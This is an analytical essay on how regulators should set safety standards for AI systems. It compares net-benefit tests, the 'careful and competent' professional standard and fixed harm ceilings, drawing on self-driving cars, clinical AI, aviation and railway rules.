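*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates deaths in each year with and without automated cars. The user supplies the assumptions, including how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, how much extra travel they cause and how human driving changes. The model does not predict whether any of these assumptions will come true.

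RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average driver | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars account for 80% of miles driven | After 40 years | After 30 years |
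| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing self-driving cars early saves about 520,000 more lives than waiting for better ones, even though people adopt the better cars faster. Kalra and Groves found that early release saved more lives in most scenarios in the short term, and that waiting did not reduce deaths in any scenario in the long term.

Much of this result follows from the assumptions. If an automated car is safer than the average driver from its first day on sale, every mile it takes over from an average driver prevents some harm. Waiting can then save lives only indirectly, for instance if the early cars would cause a lot of extra travel or their owners couldn't upgrade them. The model is mainly useful for showing how much harm delay could cause.

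The example of self-driving cars gives less support to non-inferiority margins than people might suppose, because both policies require cars to be safer than the average driver and so permit no increase in harm per mile. Selling cars slightly less safe than human drivers could save more lives later, since the cars would learn from the extra miles. But some people would die in the early years for the benefit of others, and the case for allowing this would depend on a forecast of how fast the cars improve.

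Kalra and Groves also left out public reaction. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than caution would, so she thought the right threshold was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND disclosed that her husband ran a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that he and his employers had no influence on the work.) The model also assumes each car's safety is known, but nobody had an accepted method for showing that a car was 10% safer than people. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* notes that it can take years of use to find out whether a car is safer when it comes to fatal crashes. A regulator that intends to release a car that is 10% safer may therefore release one that is 10% more dangerous.

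### What experts said about clinical AI in 2026

PHTI's report is based on a November 2025 workshop for leaders from health systems, insurers, technology developers, investment firms, universities and federal agencies. They discussed AI that adjusts blood pressure medication and chatbots that provide psychotherapy. The participants felt strongly that AI should be compared with the care people actually receive, since only about half of patients receive the care guidelines recommend. They also wanted a local baseline. For many patients, the alternative to a clinical chatbot is an unskilled therapist, a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested as a therapist, or nothing.

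The participants disagreed about how much evidence to require. Some people in the field want randomised trials, but developers release new versions so quickly that a trial of each may be infeasible. The participants were also divided on how closely clinicians should supervise the systems, and on whether to begin with low-risk patients, who are less likely to come to harm, or high-risk patients, who have more to gain. Several complained that people expect near perfection from new technology, as with self-driving cars, while tolerating the failures of existing services.

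The evidence so far comes mostly from less autonomous tools. PHTI cites randomised trials of systems that advise clinicians on blood pressure treatment but leave the decision to them. As of February 2026, no FDA-cleared product prescribed blood pressure drugs without oversight.

The report does not list patients' organisations among the groups invited to the workshop, so people who would bear the risk were also underrepresented. The participants may still be right about the comparator, but developers and investors benefit from a standard that is easy to meet.

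### Does a poor service justify a poor replacement?

The worse the present service is, the easier it is for AI to match. The workshop participants expected well-funded hospitals to ask for non-inferiority data and tests on local patients, whereas poorer ones might accept weaker evidence because their alternatives were worse. A system could then be acceptable at a struggling clinic but not at a university hospital a few miles away. The physician Robert Wachter has predicted that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

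Governments can also lower the baseline by cutting a service, which would make an AI replacement easier to approve even if the AI had not improved. Mello expects cuts to Medicaid and insurance subsidies to make it harder for Americans to see a doctor. In the district described above, the net-benefit limit rose from 3.6% to 4.4% when professionals saw fewer people.

Supporters reply that rejecting an AI system does not produce more doctors. One workshop participant warned that unrealistic demands for evidence could deny care to those who need it most. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Supporters could fairly answer that it depends on whether a doctor is available.

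Others deny that AI care will be second-rate. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that for cognitive tasks, AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors who use AI. One co-author, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who invests in AI. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that much of their evidence concerns single steps such as diagnosis, often with simulated patients, and that doing these steps better does not always make patients healthier.

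If Emanuel and his co-authors are right, the low baseline hardly matters, because the AI would pass a much stricter test. The baseline matters for systems that are better than nothing but worse than a good doctor. For those, the workshop participants wanted minimum safety standards as well as a comparison with present care. This seems sensible, but in asking for both they concede that matching present care is not always enough.

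### Who gains and who loses

A fall in total harm can hide a rise among people who had good care. Suppose the AI system in the district harms 3.0% of the people it sees:

| | 600 people who now see a professional | 400 people who now see nobody | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present service | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| AI for everyone | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| AI only for people without care | 12 | 12 | 24 |

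If the AI replaces the professionals, six fewer people are harmed overall, so it passes the net-benefit test. But among the 600 who already had care, the number harmed rises by half, which a regulator who saw only the total would miss.

A self-driving car that is safer than the average driver can also leave some people less safe, because the average includes crashes by people who were drunk or exhausted. Somebody whose own risk is 30% below average would be less safe in a car whose risk is only 10% below average. In California, a woman who could already see an experienced doctor might have gained nothing from the new law and faced a slightly higher risk of complications if she saw a new clinician instead.

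Supporters reply that there is no special reason to protect the present distribution of harm. Of the 36 people harmed today, 24 are harmed because they get no care, and a rule against making anyone worse off would leave them without it. Supporters also argue that regulators can direct the AI to people without care, as some workshop participants suggested when they proposed giving priority to patients with the most to gain. In the table, this halves harm among the 400 and leaves everyone else as they were.

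The second reply is better because it avoids the loss. The fall from 36 to 30 was a poor argument for replacing the professionals, since the gain came entirely from reaching the other 400. In practice, the two groups may be hard to keep apart. A hospital that has paid for an AI system will be tempted to use it for everyone, and patients who could see a doctor before may find that the hospital has stopped hiring doctors. A regulator could guard against this by limiting where the system may operate and requiring separate results for people who had care before.

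### Using convenience to excuse more harm

New services usually promise shorter waits, lower costs or less travel. California Healthline's *Brown Signs Legislation Allowing Certain Providers To Perform Early Abortion Procedure* quoted the bill's sponsor, who promised that no woman would have to travel very far or wait long for an early abortion. A regulator that accepts more harm in return for such benefits needs to know that they will occur. The European Medicines Agency does not let companies use assumed advantages to justify a wider margin.

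Hopkins makes a similar complaint about iCOMPARE. Supporters of long shifts argued that patients would benefit from being handed over between doctors less often. He asks why, in that case, the researchers did not have to show that patients did better. Ranji describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI adviser improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Someone who had accepted a wider margin because they expected better records would have had no health benefit to set against the extra harm.

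Supporters of the net-benefit version can answer that they don't need a wider margin, because any harm that shorter waits prevent belongs in the total, along with any harm the AI causes. Researchers could measure that total by randomising whole districts, as iCOMPARE randomised whole training programmes, and following everybody who needed care, including those who never saw anyone. Benefits that do not affect health, such as a saved journey or a lower bill, would still need a separate judgement, and the people who would bear the extra risk should have a say in it.

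## The view that AI must match a careful and competent professional

Courts judge a driver charged with careless driving against a careful and competent driver, so it is no defence that plenty of other people drive just as badly. Some people want regulators to hold machines to the same standard. They object to comparing machines with the average human driver because that average includes people who were drunk, exhausted, looking at a phone or negligent in some other way. No regulator would knowingly license such a driver, so it seems odd to license a machine for doing no worse than a group that includes them.

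Since the Bolam case of 1957, English courts have asked whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what a doctor did. A doctor therefore can't excuse a careless mistake by showing that it is common.

Care and competence are standards of conduct, and people who meet them still cause some harm. A careful driver may hit a child who runs out from behind a van. To apply such a standard to a machine, a regulator must either find out how much harm careful people cause or judge the machine's conduct directly. Britain has spent several years working on this problem for self-driving cars.

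### From three standards to one

In 2018 the British government asked the Law Commissions, the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, to review the law on automated vehicles. Their third consultation, in December 2020, received 117 responses, according to the Scottish Law Commission. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, lists the three standards that the commissions put forward:

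1. Matching a person who drives carefully and competently
2. Matching a person who never causes a crash through their own fault
3. Beating the average driver overall

The third is the easiest to meet. The second is the hardest, because it allows only crashes that are somebody else's fault. All respondents agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The commissions recommended that the law require ministers to publish a standard.

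The government of the day proposed the first option. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Several respondents asked for a more ambitious standard, but others worried that the cars couldn't meet the proposed one, or that meeting it wouldn't reduce collisions, so we can't assume that all 39% wanted safer cars. The respondents also weren't a random sample of the public.

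The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and use it to assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent ...", and that British roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

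The Act holds people to the same standard. Someone who takes back control from a self-driving car can lose legal protection for what the car did if their driving then falls below what "could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver".

The Act's two tests can give different answers. Suppose drivers as a whole have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles, and careful and competent drivers have 6. Automated cars with 8 would make the roads safer if they replaced ordinary drivers, but they would fail the first test. Automated cars with 6 would pass the first test. But if their owners sent them on extra errands, so that they drove 180 million miles for every 100 million they replaced, they would have about 11 crashes where people had 10, and would fail the second test.

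The second test resembles the net-benefit version of the previous view, applied to the whole country. British law therefore adds a condition to that view rather than rejecting it: a fall in total harm can't excuse a car that drives worse than a careful person.

### Behaviours instead of a crash rate

The department published its draft statement of safety principles in June 2026. The draft sets the safety standard at a level "equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers", the lowest the Act permits.

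None of the ten draft principles contains a number. Under them, self-driving vehicles should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave predictably. They should interact safely with emergency services and with people at particular risk, such as cyclists and children. They should operate only within their design limits, and their design should account for the territory where they drive.

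Automated vehicles should also improve road safety for all, without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This addresses a weakness of the net-benefit argument, since fewer deaths among car passengers would not excuse a large rise among motorcyclists. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to a call for evidence the previous year, reports broad support for the idea. Of the 59 who answered a question about a principle of equality and fairness, 85% supported one.

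The department chose behaviours partly because people describe good driving that way, and partly because it could build on existing tests. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the country's vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for lane-keeping systems. The Dutch authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to be admitted to driving examiner training.

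One respondent and one member of the public had suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a level similar to the safest drivers. The department gave several reasons for leaving this out:

- British trials will be too small in the short to medium term to show whether a car has met a numerical target.
- Safety varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions, so local comparisons are unreliable.
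- Crash figures arrive only after cars are on the road, too late for the decision to authorise them.

The first reason is serious. At the invented rates above, a trial fleet that drove a million miles would average 0.06 serious crashes if it matched careful drivers and 0.1 if it matched drivers as a whole, so it would probably have none in either case.

Examiners can test a car's behaviour before release, in simulation, on a track and in road trials. Regulators can also judge a single crash by how the car behaved. If it failed to slow down for a flooded road, they wouldn't need years of statistics to conclude that it didn't meet the standard of a careful and competent driver.

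The drawback is that good behaviour in a test may not lead to low harm on the road. The department considers that vehicles with these behaviours will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. It is fair to assume that good behaviour leads to safety in people, because a driver who handles ordinary traffic well can usually cope with a horse or a fallen tree. A machine's abilities may be less even. Some respondents to the call for evidence warned that automated vehicles vary less than people do and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

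A behavioural test also measures how a car drives when it is in good repair. The Institute of the Motor Industry has complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate these vehicles, as Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*.

### A standard without a margin

A statistical test of whether a car is "equivalent" to careful drivers needs a margin, because without one, a car exactly as safe as those drivers would nearly always fail. To approve such cars, the regulator has to accept that some of the cars it approves may be slightly worse, and neither the Act nor the draft specifies how much worse.

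In the example, a car with 7 serious crashes per 100 million miles is 17% worse than careful drivers and 30% better than drivers as a whole. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether to call it equivalent to a careful driver. A margin will still exist in practice, because examiners have to decide how many clumsy merges or late reactions to overlook. But outsiders can't easily see or challenge it, and officials could loosen it after seeing a popular company's results. Medicines regulators insist on fixing margins in advance to prevent this.

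Statistics will matter again once the cars are in use, because ministers must report every year on whether the cars are meeting the Act's two aims. The draft says the human drivers used for comparison should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This is the closest the department comes to a measurable definition of careful and competent, but it would still have to identify those drivers in the records, and one respondent to its call for evidence doubted that anybody could.

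The technology trade association techUK argues that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be "largely ineffective" until automated vehicles are as widely deployed as human-driven ones. A few taxis in one city are indeed weak evidence of how safe automated vehicles would be on rural roads in winter. But if a regulator waited for deployment on that scale, it would find out whether the cars met the standard long after the point when it could easily have kept them off the road.

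### Why the department rejected a higher standard

Several respondents to the call for evidence thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard. They argued that it wasn't high even for people, and that it suggested the government accepted the present number of deaths. One alternative was to require cars to be ten times safer than human drivers.

The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that many of the behaviours people suggested for one, such as anticipating hazards, were already part of careful and competent driving. The lack of a definition is not a very good reason to reject a higher standard, because the department adopted the careful and competent standard even though it reports that no clear definition of it emerged from the responses. "Ten times safer" is easy to define, although it would be hard to measure.

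The department's other reasons are better. A higher standard would add to the requirements that developers face internationally, and the department expected this to delay cars that might save lives. It also cited figures from the American robotaxi company Waymo as evidence that self-driving cars can already outperform the average driver, though it noted that the figures came from a single operator.

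The international requirements are close to the British ones. In June 2026 countries meeting at the United Nations adopted two regulations on automated driving. The department had quoted a draft of one, which requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". It relies on audits of how the manufacturer manages safety and on a safety case, in which the manufacturer sets out structured claims and evidence that its system is free from unreasonable risk. Some industry respondents wanted Britain to rely on this process and make no human comparisons of its own.

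The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, and two days later Salisbury still described the principles as a draft. BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers, reports that the final version should go before Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve it before it takes effect.

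### What the public wants

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each place. They heard from experts, discussed road scenarios and answered a survey before and after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Careful and competent" is a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles | 37.9% | 72.6% |
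| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| It is not a reasonable benchmark | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Support nearly doubled, mostly because undecided people made up their minds. The organisers showed participants a graph of driving quality that placed careful and competent drivers well above average, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was set that high. Even then, they disagreed about how far above average it should be. Some thought the phrase should mean the top 5% of drivers, while one person thought that half of all drivers qualified.

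The researchers recommended telling the public that the benchmark matches only "the very best drivers". The draft principles describe a lower standard, since a driver can be sober, attentive and law-abiding without being among the best. Some participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the government proposes.

Participants also cared about who does the checking. When asked which single kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Some expected to want less proof once the cars became familiar, as people do with aeroplanes.

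Survey experiments have produced more demanding figures. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept traffic risks of various sizes. They told some respondents that the risk came from self-driving cars and others that it came from human drivers. They then compared the risks that equal shares of each group accepted, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

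In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 people and found them reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe. The researchers attributed this to two biases, distrust of algorithms and people's tendency to think they drive better than average. A car that is only safer than the average driver seems less safe to such people than driving themselves.

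Copying these multiples into law would be a mistake, because few people know how dangerous the roads are now. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, by the British consultancy DG Cities, reports that 92% of its survey sample underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. Someone who asks for a car four times as safe as human drivers may therefore have the wrong baseline in mind. Still, the surveys suggest that many people would be disappointed by a car only as safe as human drivers, and DG Cities found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support.

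### Should machines face a stricter standard than people?

One of several arguments for requiring AI to be safer than a careful and competent professional is that a single flaw can affect every car a company runs, while a negligent driver endangers only the people on one road. But requiring a lower average crash rate addresses that danger only indirectly. A fleet could be ten times safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic and still have a flaw that affects every car on the first icy morning of the year. Limiting the number of cars, or where they may drive, would address the danger more directly.

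Another argument for a higher standard is that some people exposed to an AI's risks didn't choose to be. The passenger in a self-driving taxi chose to ride in it, but a cyclist beside it had no say. The cyclist didn't choose the human drivers either, so the argument supports protecting cyclists from extra risk more than it supports a higher standard overall. It has more force where AI removes a choice people used to have, such as getting a second opinion from a different doctor.

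People also want somebody to blame. Respondents to the call for evidence observed that society forgives human errors more readily than machine errors. A person who makes a fatal mistake can feel remorse, lose a licence or go to prison, and the law can consider how tired or frightened they were. Part of this concern is about accountability, which a lower crash rate would not provide. A company could partly address this concern by answering for its cars' mistakes and compensating the victims.

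The argument from correctability is the most persuasive of the four because it rests on a real difference between machines and people. Nobody can cure every human driver of inattention, but a company that finds a fault in its software can often correct it in every car, so it has less excuse for leaving a known fault in place. This supports raising the standard over time, but it does not show that the first cars must exceed the "careful and competent" standard. Some respondents proposed that regulators start with that standard as a minimum and reassess it as the technology improves.

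Opponents of a stricter standard reply that it would lead to more deaths. In the earlier example, a car with 5 serious crashes per 100 million miles is safer than careful drivers, but a rule that cars must be ten times safer than drivers as a whole would keep it off the road until its rate fell to 1. Until then, there would be five more serious crashes for every 100 million miles that ordinary people drove in its place. In RAND's model of self-driving cars, described in the previous section, waiting also did great harm of this kind.

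Public reactions to individual crashes may make such delays more likely. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo taxi collided with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...*, says many people who saw a photograph of the scene took it as conclusive proof that such cars are dangerous and should be banned. Few people would draw that conclusion about human drivers from one collision. A participant in the Leicester workshops similarly argued that automated cars deserve some of the leniency that people give each other.

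The same objection applies, less strongly, to the careful and competent standard. The car with 8 serious crashes would also have prevented some harm, but the standard keeps it off the road. The lost benefit could be greater in medicine. In the district described earlier, the AI system would do worse than careful professionals, yet it would halve the harm among people who now see nobody. Supporters of the standard can answer that patients rely on a licence to know whom they can trust, and that people without a doctor deserve that assurance as much as anybody else. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help the people in the district who would come to harm because the regulator refused the system a licence.

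## The view that harm needs a fixed ceiling

A regulator that holds an AI system to the standard of current care, or of a careful professional, must first find out how much harm human professionals cause. Some people think the regulator should instead set a maximum rate of harm and require developers to show that their systems stay below it, regardless of how well humans perform.

One reason for a fixed ceiling is that human performance changes over time. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, deaths in railway accidents rose by 23.1% between 2021 and 2023, to 841, then fell to 750 in 2024. A system that had to match the railways' latest record would have faced an easier test in 2023 than in 2021, although nobody had decided that more deaths were acceptable.

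Human performance is also hard to measure, even in an industry that investigates its accidents thoroughly. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, says in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft manufacturers, that putting a probability on mistakes by flight crews or maintenance staff is not currently feasible. Where human performance can be measured, it may be too poor to copy. If only half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend, a system that does equally well is hardly safe.

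### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft manufacturers have worked with numerical ceilings for decades. The FAA sorts failures by the harm they would do, and permits the more serious ones less often:

| Type of failure | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
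| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

These are orders of magnitude, so a manufacturer that calculates a probability of three in a billion for a catastrophic failure may still pass.

A scale like this would improve on the single rate of harm in the earlier worked examples, which counted a mild infection the same as a death. With it, a medical regulator could tolerate fairly frequent minor errors from an AI system while setting a much lower ceiling for fatal ones.

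The figure of one in a billion goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were working out how to certify Concorde. They reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, so accidents of this kind should happen less than once per 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has no more than 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives one per billion hours for each.

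The regulators assumed that an aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures because analysing all the hazards together was impractical. The ceiling therefore applies to each type of failure rather than to the whole aircraft. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one accident per million hours, which was the rate from all causes in the 1960s. An AI doctor could presumably make fatal mistakes in far more than 100 ways, and nobody has a list of them.

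The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe, but it does not treat the figures as targets for the accident rate. It also requires manufacturers to assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to design the aircraft so that the failure would not be catastrophic.

### A ceiling for self-driving vehicles

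In a footnote to Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, the European Commission suggests that manufacturers could aim for no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation when they bring a vehicle to market. The Commission says it based this figure on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

Neither the Commission nor the JRC, its research centre, shows the calculation behind the figure. In its guidance, the JRC explains that the figure reflects accidents among all drivers and does not account for the performance of careful and competent drivers or for the best available technology. Under the regulation, however, manufacturers are to consider both where they have data.

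The choice of unit affects how strict a limit is. A limit of one death per 10 million hours allows two deaths per billion kilometres for a vehicle that averages 50 km/h, but five for a shuttle bus that averages 20 km/h. French officials used distance instead. DGITM's *Accident data for safety validation* (2022) calculates accident rates per kilometre for motorway driving and urban public transport, and assumes that the rates for conventional vehicles can serve as the reference for automated ones.

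A fixed rate also permits more deaths as a fleet grows. At the EU figure, 1,500 vehicles each operating ten hours a day would cause about one death every two years, while a million would cause 365 a year. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2018), who compared the risks people accept in other fields, concluded that the acceptable risk depends partly on the share of vehicles that are automated. The JRC suggests that manufacturers might tighten their criteria over time.

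The figure is only a suggestion. Manufacturers may use another measure, such as injuries or collisions, if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added safety rules for vehicles that park themselves, so that manufacturers could eventually sell them in unlimited numbers, but left the footnote unchanged.

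### Two railway rules

Railway engineers often use a French rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. It may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another.

GAMAB amounts to a comparison with a margin of zero, and EU railway law includes a similar option. Van Veen (2014) explains in *Is it safe enough?* that a company that changes part of the railway can justify the risk by following codes of practice, comparing the change with similar systems or estimating the risk directly. The method assumes that the present situation is safe.

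EU lawmakers made the same assumption when they set limits for whole countries. The European Commission based the first railway safety targets on existing performance, so that safety would not decline in any member state. As a result, the limit for passengers is 2.73 deaths per billion train-kilometres in the United Kingdom, 8.13 in Germany and 170 in Bulgaria, with serious injuries counted as fractions of a death (European Commission, 2012). Bulgaria's limit is 62 times the British one, though presumably nobody thinks Bulgarian passengers deserve less protection.

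The EU has common design targets for technical equipment, as opposed to the railway as a whole. ERA, the EU's railway agency, defines a "highly improbable" failure as one that happens no more than once per billion operating hours, the same figure as in aviation.

A German rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from natural deaths instead. In its usual form, it puts the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the age group least likely to die, at about 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anyone's risk of death. The limit is only a twentieth because people are exposed to many technologies at once.

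MEM can be much stricter than a limit based on past accidents. Suppose someone rides alone in a self-driving car that exactly meets the EU's road figure, and every death it causes is a passenger's. They would use up a year's allowance under MEM in 100 hours of riding, or about 16 minutes a day spread over the year. In reality, some deaths would be among pedestrians and other road users, so the passenger could ride longer.

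### One pilot at the controls

Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so the crew can rest. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines use fewer pilots. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

For the *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres listed situations that crews face, from routine radio calls to engine failures, and examined what would change if one pilot were asleep. They also reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two flight simulator experiments. One was on fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the other was on normal flying and equipment failures. The pilots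 flew alone in shifts of 150 minutes, which included time to wake and brief the other pilot.

The researchers found several things that a lone pilot and the available technology could not do as well as two pilots:

- **Noticing that a pilot is ill.** In an earlier simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. No available instrument detects everything a colleague would, such as sweating or illogical behaviour. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.
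- **Catching mistakes.** During a simulated medical emergency, one lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.
- **Helping at short notice.** People can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what has happened and put on a mask.

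Fatigue made these problems worse. In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The research did not show that single-pilot cruising is more dangerous. The fatigue experiment had few participants, and manufacturers had not supplied details of the equipment meant to compensate for the missing pilot. Crews dealt equally well with an engine fire whether or not one pilot had been resting, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire broke out, so the test provides little evidence of how a pilot would cope alone.

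AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that anyone could ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level. Its members' jobs are at stake, but its worries about illness, fatigue and workload are much the same as the researchers'.

Aviation has the best-known numerical ceiling, but it covers equipment, not pilots' mistakes. When researchers considered whether to remove one of the two pilots, they fell back on a comparison with humans. Nobody can put a reliable number on pilots' mistakes, so nobody can calculate how many accidents the second pilot prevents, or how reliable a machine would have to be to replace them. The researchers could only go through the second pilot's tasks and ask who or what would do each one.

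The aviation rule against single catastrophic failures is still useful here. If only one pilot is awake, a heart attack becomes a single failure that the aircraft must be able to survive. The researchers estimate that pilots aged 55 to 65 have around a one in a million chance of sudden and complete incapacitation. If this is per flight hour, as seems likely, it is a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic equipment failure.

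Other professionals also do useful things besides their main task. A triage nurse may notice that somebody in the waiting room has got worse, or that a colleague has misread a chart. A developer who tests only whether an AI system ranks patients correctly won't find out what else the hospital loses by replacing the nurse. A doctor whom the system calls in for difficult cases will need time to catch up, like a pilot who has just woken.

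### Most ceilings come from past performance

All the figures above except MEM came from human performance, even though a ceiling is supposed to free regulators from relying on it. The British regulators started from the accident rate of their time, and JAA's *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance, also starts from about one serious accident per million flight hours. The EU's road figure comes from crashes that mostly involved human drivers, and its railway limits come from each country's record.

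In practice, a regulator who sets a ceiling usually bases it on a single measurement of past human performance. This protects the public if performance later declines, but the ceiling becomes lax if people improve and nobody lowers it. If the original data were poor, the error stays in the ceiling. A regulator who sets a ceiling for AI doctors would have the same problems measuring human doctors as one who compares the two directly.

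### Blocking a system that is safer than people

A fixed ceiling can exclude an AI system that would reduce harm, as can a rule that self-driving cars must be ten times safer than human drivers. If professionals harm 2.0% of the people they deal with, a ceiling of 1.0% rules out a system that harms 1.5%. A ceiling can also allow a system that is worse than the professionals it replaces. If they harmed only 0.4%, the same ceiling would allow a system that harmed 0.9%, more than twice as many people.

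The regulator can easily fix the second problem by also requiring a system to pass a comparison with people. The first is harder to fix. Supporters of a ceiling can say that some rates of harm are intolerable whoever causes them, but then they should also want to stop the professionals, who cause more harm.

A strict ceiling on harm is much easier to defend when people have a safe alternative to the new system. Passengers who couldn't fly on Concorde could take a slower aircraft, so a strict limit delayed them by a few hours. But without an AI doctor, patients may have to see a more dangerous human one, or nobody.

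### Showing compliance by design

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers can't test an aircraft long enough to observe the permitted rate and have to argue from its design instead. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed. If the main part fails once per million flight hours, the aircraft will lose both about once per billion hours.

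This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as a design error, a maintenance mistake or a fire that damages both parts. It also doesn't accept a calculated probability as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. Engineers can't test every state of a complex system, so the FAA relies partly on a disciplined development process, in which engineers check that the requirements are complete and the design meets them.

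AI developers would find it difficult to show that mistakes are independent. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1 case in 1,000, and a second copy checks its work. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in one case in a million. But if the second copy misses 30% of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong in 300 cases in a million.

### Work without backups or failure records

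Aviation's method needs backups that fail separately, warnings when something breaks and records of how often parts fail. Many professions lack some or all of these:

- **Benefits officials** often decide a claim alone, and nothing alerts them when they wrongly refuse one. If the claimant gives up instead of appealing, the mistake may never appear in any record.
- **Family doctors and psychotherapists** usually see people without a colleague present. A missed cancer may come to light years later at another hospital, and if a patient in therapy gets worse, it is hard to tell whether the therapist was at fault.
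- **Drivers** have no second driver to take over, but police and insurers record many of their crashes. A regulator can therefore estimate a ceiling for self-driving cars, although the human driver's job offers no model for a backup.

Surgery is closer to aviation, because several people are present and monitors sound an alarm when a patient's condition changes. But patients vary more than aircraft parts do, so failure rates are harder to predict.

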